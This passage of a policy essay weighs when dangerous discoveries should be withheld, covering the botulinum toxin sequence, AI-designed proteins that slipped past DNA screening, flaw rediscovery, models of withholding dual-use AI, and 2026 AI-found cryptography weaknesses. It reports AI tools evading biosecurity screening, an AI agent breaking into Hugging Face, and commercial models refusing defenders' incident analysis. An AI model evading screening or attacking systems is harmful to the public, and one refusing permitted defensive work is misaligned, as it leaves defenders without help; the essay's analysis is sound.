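NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reconstructed the delay from interviews and internal emails. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterium in 2011, to find out whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile would work, and received it in January 2014. In September 2012 an official wrote to Arnon that if the talk went on without result, he would "simply declare defeat". Arnon also refused requests from specialists in Germany and Wisconsin.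 He told the German specialist, Andreas Rummel, to search Google for Iran and botulinum. Rummel said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories identify patients poisoned by the toxin.

The California department told reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence kept secret. It later admitted that this was untrue. Federal officials had supported publishing the discovery and had never recommended leaving out the sequence.

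When scientists at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin finally tested the toxin, a licensed antitoxin blocked it completely. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that the Californians might have used an older and weaker product. Government scientists who knew of her early results had already published the sequence in December 2014. Arnon's alarm did have some basis, though. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the standard types.

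The secrecy kept the sequence from would-be poisoners for about fourteen months after the discovery became public. No one knows whether that protected anyone. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone posed any threat, and Leonard Smith, an army scientist who had waited years for the bacterium, said he did not know whether Arnon's fears were justified. The harm is easier to see. For more than two years the government could not check whether its stockpiled antitoxin worked, and if it had really failed, work on a replacement would have started two years late. The secrecy also prolonged the mistaken belief used to justify it, because other scientists could not test Arnon's claim without the material he was withholding.

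Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the biosecurity board, approved of leaving the sequence out of the paper. But he thought vetted laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner, perhaps before publication, and should have been given the sequence in confidence. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research hold such data, or that the secrecy end on a set date.

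### AI-designed proteins

Ten years later, *Science* tried something close to Keim's third party when it published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the gene for a dangerous protein. The paper reports that AI design tools could rewrite such proteins so that the software missed some of them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the researchers, explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the same tools may lead to new medicines.

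The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* had rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. He endowed a nonprofit to set levels of access and decide how much each applicant may see. *Science* had never published a paper this way before.

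The arrangement avoids two of the faults in the botulinum case, because someone other than the discoverers decides who gets the details and an approved scientist can check the result. Screening companies could also remedy the problem by improving their software, and Microsoft's *What does it mean to paraphrase a protein?* reports that updated screening is now in use. In this respect the finding was more like a software flaw than a new virus. But the arrangement is little more than a year old, and even a perfect record would not show that any applicant turned away had meant harm. The nonprofit could more usefully publish how many people apply and how long approved scientists wait.

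### Repair and rediscovery in software

Biology offers only a handful of cases, but software companies repair thousands of flaws, enough to study statistically. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. It found that companies were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once a flaw was public. They also responded faster to severe flaws.

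This result supports setting a deadline, because a company that expects publicity has a reason to hurry. It does not show that disclosure makes users safer overall, because a repair protects only those who install it, and the announcement that hurries the company also informs attackers. The result is also of little help in judging findings that nobody can repair.

Secrecy protects people only until attackers find the flaw themselves, and two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart, studied about 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret in order to exploit them. It estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other widely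 used software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

The disagreement matters to someone like Ines, the researcher who waits 90 days for a company to repair its hospital pumps. The chance that someone else finds the flaw she found in that time is about 1.5% at RAND's rate and 20% at the Android rate, compared with 14% in the invented example.

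Much of the gap probably arises because the studies sampled different kinds of flaw. Professionals had chosen to keep and use the flaws in RAND's sample, so those may have been unusually hard to find. The other sample came largely from popular programs that many people search for flaws at the same time, often for a reward. An obscure hospital pump may attract few researchers, but it may also have many flaws that are easy to find. More seriously, both studies count only reported rediscoveries, so they miss any criminal who finds a flaw and uses it quietly.

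Both also predate AI systems that can search for flaws, which have probably made rediscovery faster. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites two findings from Britain's AI Security Institute that suggest this. In July 2026 the institute reported that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests the lag was six to ten months. It also estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with the cheapest open one it priced.

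If only the best model can find a flaw today, a cheap, freely available one may therefore be able to find it about half a year from now. But these figures compare test scores and list prices, and do not measure how often two people with AI tools find the same flaw. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack. AI helps defenders too. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that verifies flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly repairs followed.

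### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework helps explain why secrecy seems to have worked for carbon and achieved so little for the botulinum toxin. They consider what attackers could discover or use for themselves, whether defenders already know of the danger, how many more people would work on a solution after disclosure, and how much that solution would cost to spread.

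German physicists in 1940 had the skill to use the carbon figure but had measured it wrongly themselves, and publishing it would not have helped anyone defend against an atomic bomb. Few terrorists could have turned the botulinum toxin sequence into a weapon, while several laboratories were waiting to use it for diagnosis and treatment. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but would not have helped anyone build better shelters.

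Under one proposal, researchers should not justify publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing. They should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. In 1939 Joliot refused to withhold his findings, partly because he feared that others would publish, and his decision made secrecy pointless for everybody else. The advice is sound when a field is small enough to agree. But when rivals have already refused, a scientist who keeps quiet may protect nobody, and in that case she lacks the realistic prospect of success that would justify breaking a duty to disclose.

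Withholding a technology sometimes delays its spread only briefly. OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 but held back the largest version for 264 days. During that time, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to prove that withholding it was futile. But some fraudsters may not have been able to copy the model as these computer science students did. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging secrecy only by the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less talent and computing power.

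"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It based this on general features of the two fields and had no data on attacks. The main worries about AI in 2020 were fake text and cloned voices, which nobody can patch. Many of today's most worrying abilities involve finding flaws in software, which can often be repaired, so part of the paper's case for caution is now weaker. The part about unskilled attackers may be stronger, because a model can supply the skill they lack.

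### Whom withholding delays

Commey uses a mathematical model to examine whom a developer delays by withholding a dual-use AI model. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the model, copy it by training on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains free software, usually can't do any of these. Withholding delays only those who can't get the capability another way, and they may be mostly defenders.

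In the model, each group waits a random time for a substitute, which is equally likely to arrive at any moment. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 a year for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so attackers wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. Time with the capability counts for less the further off it is, according to a discount rate ρ. A group with arrival rate λ has a discounted time with the capability of λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

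Take a discount rate of 5%, again only as an illustration. Someone who had the capability from the start and kept it forever would have 1 / 0.05, or 20, discounted years of it. Attackers get 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) of that, which is 95%, or 19 years. Defenders get 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), which is 93.3%, or about 18.67 years. The attackers' advantage is the difference:

20 × (0.950 − 0.933) = 0.33 years

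So withholding the model gives attackers, on average, about four months more with the capability than defenders. With Commey's discount rate of 35%, the advantage shrinks to about two months. The discount rate doesn't affect which group is ahead, because that depends only on who finds substitutes faster. At these rates of finding substitutes, defenders would still get one first about 42% of the time.

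The developer may still be right to withhold the model, because release could lead to more attacks even if it narrowed the gap between defenders and sophisticated attackers. After a year of withholding, sophisticated attackers would have a 61% chance of having a substitute, and defenders a 50% chance. Releasing the model at the start would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for those attackers and 50 for defenders. But opportunists, such as a teenager who wants to break into his school's network, may have almost no other way to get the capability, so release could add nearly 100 points for them.

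A developer could instead give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later, much as a researcher tells a software company about a flaw before the public. Commey points out that receiving the model protects nobody. Defenders have to find the flaws, test the repairs and install them. A head start is useful only if they finish before attackers get a substitute and before the public release, whichever comes first. If μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the attackers' rate and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance of success is:

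μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table gives the chance for two pairs of rates that Commey uses.

| Length of head start | Defenders need 5 months on average, attackers 13 | Defenders need 2 years on average, attackers 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No public release | 72% | 11% |

Extending the head start from three months to a year helps fast defenders a good deal, but extending it beyond a year makes almost no difference to fast or slow defenders. Slow defenders gain little from any amount of waiting and would gain far more from help installing repairs. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to results, such as tested repairs and support for organisations that could not otherwise install them. The choice of defenders also matters, because a head start for the largest banks does not protect a rural hospital.

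Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey narrowed the range, the share for permanent restriction fell to 7.7%, and when he widened it, the share rose to 32.3%. The model can show which facts a decision depends on, but nobody has yet measured how long attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, or how many opportunists a release would equip.

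In one incident, restrictions did slow a defender. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Commey cautions that a single case is not enough to establish how often this happens or how much time defenders lose. Similar refusals may also have stopped attackers elsewhere, who would have had no reason to report it.

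Developers could collect much of the missing evidence by recording who asked for access, how long approval took, when defenders had protection in place and when an equivalent model appeared elsewhere. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or never protected anyone.

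## Was it right to withhold the encryption weaknesses AI found in 2026?

On 5 December 2026 the rival AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not tell the public which algorithms are weak, how an attack would work or exactly when they had found the weaknesses. Like Ines with her hospital pump, they gave a warning but withheld the method. Unlike the pump, which its manufacturer could repair in 90 days, an encryption algorithm cannot be repaired.

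Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It keeps emails, bank transfers and medical records private, and a related technique, the digital signature, lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. Much of this depends on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. According to a technology review from Stanford (2026), working out the private key from the public one should take longer than the age of the universe, unless someone builds a large enough quantum computer.

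If a programmer makes a mistake in an encryption program, the maker can send out a corrected version. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the algorithm, however well written, and the only remedy is a different algorithm, which the computers at both ends of a connection have to adopt. Some devices check their own software with an algorithm built into a chip, and The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that such devices may need "costly hardware replacement". Under the British timetable in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, large organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish switching by 2035. A new algorithm also cannot protect messages that spies have already copied and are storing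 until they can read them.

### An export warning in 1977

Cryptographers first clashed with the NSA over publication in the 1970s. The agency breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it has an interest in what the public knows about both. Martin Hellman of Stanford and Whitfield Diffie had recently introduced public-key cryptography, and Hellman's group was due to present new work at a symposium in October 1977. In July of that year, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers as a private member. He warned that publishing such papers might break arms export law, which then covered cryptography. The institute passed the warning on.

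Stanford's lawyer thought the presentation would be legal but could not promise that a court would agree, and he said the university would defend Hellman. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig had more to lose from a long court case, so on the lawyer's advice Hellman gave the talks in their place, and he was not prosecuted.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary review. Researchers would send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers were free to refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought any such restraint was unnecessary.

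Hellman's work gave people new ways to protect their messages, so suppressing it would have deprived the public of a defence. Withholding ways to break encryption, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, is easier to justify. The voluntary review is the closer precedent, because the companies also consulted the government about what to publish and mentioned no law requiring them to.

### Attacks that Anthropic published

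Anthropic had published its earlier findings in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers developed with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's encryption standards, was considering it as a scheme that would withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to improve on the best known attack. The work needed to break the smallest version fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

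The second attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a very widely used cipher. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only when that is reduced to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but the attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, about 4 × 10^31, which nobody could do.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. In July it published both papers, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme. Further secrecy would have protected nobody, since no deployed product used HAWK, and publication stopped people from adopting a weak scheme. Willison (2026)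 quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at this work at about the best possible time, because the world was already changing its algorithms.

In November Anthropic had a more sensitive result, a new attack that unreleased Claude models had found on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST had published these two standards in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. Both rely on lattices, which are repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic presented the work at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. It also sent drafts to the US government and outside cryptographers. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* describes a group of 21, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, that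 worked with the company on the results.

The attack turned out not to be a practical threat. It needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and it beats older methods only for keys much longer than anyone uses. Anthropic published it on 30 November along with three other papers, which increased its confidence in a different kind of lattice. The review group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

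### The warnings of 2 and 5 December

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies revealed in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not think this an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported the call to upgrade.

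Many people assumed that the agencies were reacting to the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* both linked the advisory to the papers. If so, the advice was puzzling, because the NSA was hurrying people towards standards that Anthropic had just made look slightly weaker.

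Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and promised more safeguards to stop models from helping to attack widely used cryptography.

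| | HAWK and AES attacks | Lattice papers | Weaknesses announced on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to systems in use | None | None at the key lengths people use | Some, but not immediate, according to the companies |
| Who heard before the public | HAWK's designers, the US government, industry partners | Outside cryptographers, the US government | The US government and at least one other company |
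| What the companies published | Papers, code for HAWK, the model's reasoning on AES | Four papers with proofs | That weaknesses exist, and what to do about them |
| What they withheld | Details of some lesser attacks that they were still checking | Nothing important, after a few weeks' delay | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates |

### The reported request to stop

Everything in the table comes from named organisations or people. Accounts of what the NSA asked for in private come from reporters citing anonymous sources.

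The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the government since the summer. They had told it that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, partly because it feared that China would steal the work.

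Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering much broader rules. A Chinese summary of the report, *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), lists three proposals. Researchers at AI companies would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses with commercial models, and the NSA would review every major codebreaking discovery made with AI before publication. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory, how far they would reach or who would enforce them.

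Reuters's informants said that all three companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November, but VandeHei thought it unclear whether they all had. On 5 December the companies wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took as a sign that the tests were continuing. The companies may have paused the search for new attacks but not routine testing. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the request.

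### Was the danger grave enough?

If someone could break the cryptography in common use, most of the harm would be to privacy and property, but some of it could be lethal. An attacker might use a forged digital signature to install their own software on a hospital pump, and decrypted messages could identify informants to the people they inform on.

It is much harder to say how likely this is. VandeHei's account suggests that an attack is conceivable with enough computing power. *Is your private data safe?* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that Dev Ojha, a cryptographer guessing from the public statements, suspected an attack might cost tens to hundreds of trillions of dollars. If he is right, publishing the method would not let anyone read a stranger's email right away, and readers might wonder why it needs to be secret.

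The best argument for withholding the weaknesses is that attacks improve. Anthropic's work on AES built on a long series of published papers, and the model needed only about a week to find the idea. Publishing an attack on working encryption would give every capable team in the world the same kind of start. The lattice attack was so far from practical use that publishing it carried little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought the weaknesses they withheld were closer to practical use, but they have not said how much closer.

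Stored messages make the case for secrecy stronger. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether an organisation is changing its cryptography in time. Suppose its data must stay secret for x years, changing the algorithms will take y years, and attackers will be able to break the old ones in z years. The organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

For example, a clinic might need to keep its records secret for ten years and take four years to change its encryption, while attackers need eight years to break the old encryption. A record sent just before the change is complete must stay secret until year 14, but an attacker who copied it can read it from year eight, six years too soon. A warning can shorten the changeover by persuading the clinic to hurry. Withholding the method may lengthen the time attackers need, which is the only protection left for messages that spies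 have already copied.

### Was the warning usable?

Organisations with enough staff could act on the warning without knowing how the attack works. MeriTalk lists the steps the NSA recommended, such as making an inventory of the algorithms in use, writing the new standards into purchasing contracts and planning to replace hardware that cannot be updated. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that agencies should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

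Organisations could replace their encryption more effectively if they knew which algorithm was weak. A hospital may protect its records with one algorithm and check its pumps' software with another, and without that information it cannot tell which to replace first. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the agencies' joint statement contained no timetable, technical requirements or details of the affected cryptography. The NSA's more detailed advice was for national security systems. For most other users, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a "measured approach", as Otto reports. That advice is hard to reconcile with two companies rushing to finish by mid-2027, a deadline that may be the most informative thing they published.

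One sentence saying that the discoveries did not affect the new standards would have prevented the confusion of 2 December without helping an attacker. For three days, a careful reader could have concluded that those standards were the ones in danger and put off adopting them.

### Was less secrecy possible?

The companies could have named the algorithm and withheld only the method. The argument against this is that rivals would then know where to look, and searching has become cheap. If $100,000 and 60 hours were enough to find a flaw in HAWK, a foreign intelligence agency could easily afford to run a capable model on one algorithm for months.

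But the companies have already revealed part of the answer. The weak cryptography is in use, and switching to the post-quantum standards avoids the problem, which suggests that the weakness is in one of the few older public-key algorithms. There was another hint on 3 December, when Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic curve cryptography. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it attacked P-256, and Google and Mozilla may have had other reasons. Withholding the name therefore slows attackers a little and makes defenders slightly less efficient, so people could reasonably decide either to withhold it or to publish it.

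Withholding the exact dates is harder to defend. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside can check this without the dates. Readers can narrow them down anyway. Anthropic wrote on 28 July that the HAWK and AES attacks were the strongest it had found so far, so it presumably found the others later, and before October if it really stopped then. The dates might reveal something about how quickly its models improved, but the companies have given no reason for withholding them.

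The companies could also have asked outsiders to confirm the findings. Anthropic did this for the lattice papers, whose proofs the public could read anyway. But the companies mentioned no independent reviewers for the weaknesses they kept secret, where the public needs them more. A few members of the review group could have read the methods in confidence and reported whether the danger was real and the advice sound. As the quantum group showed, a zero-knowledge proof can sometimes provide this assurance instead. A simpler method is to recover the private key for a published test key, as Anthropic did with two small HAWK keys, although a full-sized test might require too much computation here.

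Confidential review would carry some risk of a leak. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the lattice paper, posted its title in scrambled form on 29 November, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. The companies could sensibly have reduced that risk by choosing three reviewers instead of 21, but the risk is a poor reason to have none.

### Panic and unequal briefing

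Some critics thought Anthropic should have published the lattice papers sooner. thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, follows the rumours day by day. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the companies were sitting on cryptographic discoveries, and within days people were claiming that AI had broken RSA-2048, an older public-key algorithm that banks rely on. Elliot Glazer complained that everyone who had kept the paper secret for weeks had "caused unnecessary panic". Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, made a similar criticism in ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

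Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames the commentators instead and wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure. She is right that a few weeks of checking is not unreasonable, because nobody could know that the lattice attack was harmless until Anthropic and the cryptographers had tried to extend it. But rumours are predictable when dozens of people are told a secret, so whoever plans a confidential review should have a public statement ready for when it leaks.

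Anthropic's reassurance on 30 November was also less complete than it seemed. The company wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was true of the lattice papers, but Anthropic almost certainly knew by then about the other weaknesses, which do concern today's systems. Some reporters concluded that current encryption was unaffected. In Kant's terms, the company was reticent and did not lie, but many readers came away with a false belief about what worried them. Anthropic could have avoided this by adding that it was discussing separate findings with the government.

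Investors reacted to each announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.5% on the day it published the lattice papers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week while cybersecurity stocks soared. It describes the joint statement of 5 December as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier confusion. Falling prices are a reason to tell everyone at the same moment, but not in themselves a reason to stay silent, since owners of an asset have a claim to know that it is less secure than they thought.

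Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was told about the weaknesses early. La Nacion's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the company: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." Briefing Cloudflare early was sensible because it can upgrade the connections of many websites at once. But anyone who knew in advance could have sold cryptocurrency before the price fell. There is no public evidence that anybody did. Once the danger has passed, the companies could reduce suspicion by publishing a list of who knew and when.

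### Trusting the NSA

The companies told the government first, and the NSA has a conflict of interest. It needs to protect American systems, but it also breaks codes, and a secret weakness in everyone's encryption would help it do that.

The NSA has abused this position before. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), a partisan article that draws on well-documented events, describes the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator used in encryption. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had pushed the flawed generator into a NIST standard. Reuters later reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in a popular product, though RSA denied trying to weaken its products. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who tried in 2015 to stop NIST from consulting the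 NSA on weakening standards, now expects AI to expose more such back doors.

Nothing published so far suggests that the 2026 weaknesses are back doors. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, whereas someone had to design the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG. But only people who have seen the findings can confirm this, which is another reason to let independent cryptographers see them.

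People who distrust the NSA can still safely follow its advice to move to post-quantum standards. The review group, whose members do not work for the agency, recommended the same move and encouraged hybrid systems, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. A hybrid would protect its users even if one of the new standards had a secret flaw.

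The history of Dual_EC_DRBG is a better argument against letting the NSA alone decide when the methods become public. If the agency is using them to read foreign messages, it has a reason to prefer secrecy long after ordinary users would benefit from disclosure. Telling the government first was reasonable, because no private company can coordinate a change to the whole internet. NIST, foreign standards bodies and the makers of browsers and chips should have heard soon afterwards, since they have to carry out the change. The companies have not said whether these groups were told.

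### Can anyone keep mathematics secret?

Anthropic and OpenAI said they search for weaknesses because they want to know what a model can do before they release it, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports responsible disclosure when people need time to assess a finding and protect themselves, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser's reasons are that cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in the subject, but her argument does not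 depend on it.

Her distinction is sound, because these weaknesses are an existing hazard. If American companies stop looking, everyone who relies on the weak algorithms is still exposed to whoever keeps looking. The case for a pause is that a discovery creates something to steal, and CBS News notes that AI companies have recently shown how vulnerable they are to hacking. That could justify stopping for a few weeks while they secure their computers, but not a ban of several years.

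The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's approach would fail because foreign companies could do the same research freely and nobody can monopolise mathematics. Other sources said that researchers were frustrated, that Chinese models were only 90 days behind by one estimate, and that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified them. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, so requiring security clearances would also exclude some of the people best able to find a defence.

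Soghoian's point is stronger against a permanent secret than a temporary one. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) also mentions a second attack on HAWK, by a separate team that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a different mathematical approach. Rivals with comparable models will probably find the withheld methods too, perhaps before most organisations have changed their algorithms. Even a year's delay would still help organisations that use it to make the change, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own changes sooner than that.

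On the available evidence, the companies were right to withhold the methods. They have not justified withholding them indefinitely, and they have given no date or condition for releasing them. Waiting for the last organisation to upgrade could take until 2035 or longer. It would be better to review the decision every few months, and to publish once the main browsers, cloud services and banks have upgraded or someone else has published the same attack. Stored messages are a reason to wait somewhat longer, but secrecy stops protecting them once a hostile agency finds the method itself.

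The review group has also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Readers could use some of this information to identify the weak algorithm by elimination, so the companies may have to leave out the older algorithms for now. They could publish the results for the new standards immediately. People hurrying to install these replacements would then know how thoroughly they have been tested.

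## Is it fair for developers to withhold what they profit from?

The complaint is that a developer tells the public a capability is too dangerous to share, then keeps using it or selling it to customers it chooses. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell restricted access to AI models whose full abilities they consider too dangerous for general release. Nobody has suggested that either company sold the encryption weaknesses they kept secret in December 2026.

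Making money from something dangerous is not unfair in itself. Drug companies sell medicines that patients can get only on prescription, and few people object. But a regulator decides which medicines need a prescription, and a doctor decides who gets one. An AI developer usually decides both what to restrict and who gets access, and it also makes money from the product.

The complaint contains four objections, each based on a different principle:

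- conflict of interest: the developer profits from its own judgement that the capability is dangerous, although impartiality requires that nobody be the judge in their own case;
- free-riding: it built the capability partly on other people's published research and now publishes little in return, which violates reciprocity;
- exclusive use: it does what it forbids others to do, which violates universalisability, the requirement to accept for oneself any rule one imposes on others in the same position;
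- unequal protection: only the customers or countries it chooses get tools to defend themselves, which is unjust if the others are in as much danger.

### Who got Mythos and Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Between them, they would get up to $100 million in free credits, and then pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output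 tokens.

All 11 named partners were American. Britain was the only other country with which Anthropic had shared the model, according to Antena 3's *„Mai rău decât o bombă nucleară”*, a Romanian summary of a *New York Times* report. European officials soon complained. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Theurer wanted European governments to make an official request to Anthropic, "or rather the United States", according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). OpenAI took the opportunity to offer European banks its own GPT-5.5 (Payment Expert, 2026).

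In June Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water and healthcare sectors. British banks still had no access in mid-July. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the British government's AI adviser for banking took this as a sign that the country urgently needed its own AI.

Anthropic and the American government both decided which countries got access. Anthropic had released an improved model in two versions on 9 June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those filters removed for chosen users. Three days later, an American export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos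 Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval.

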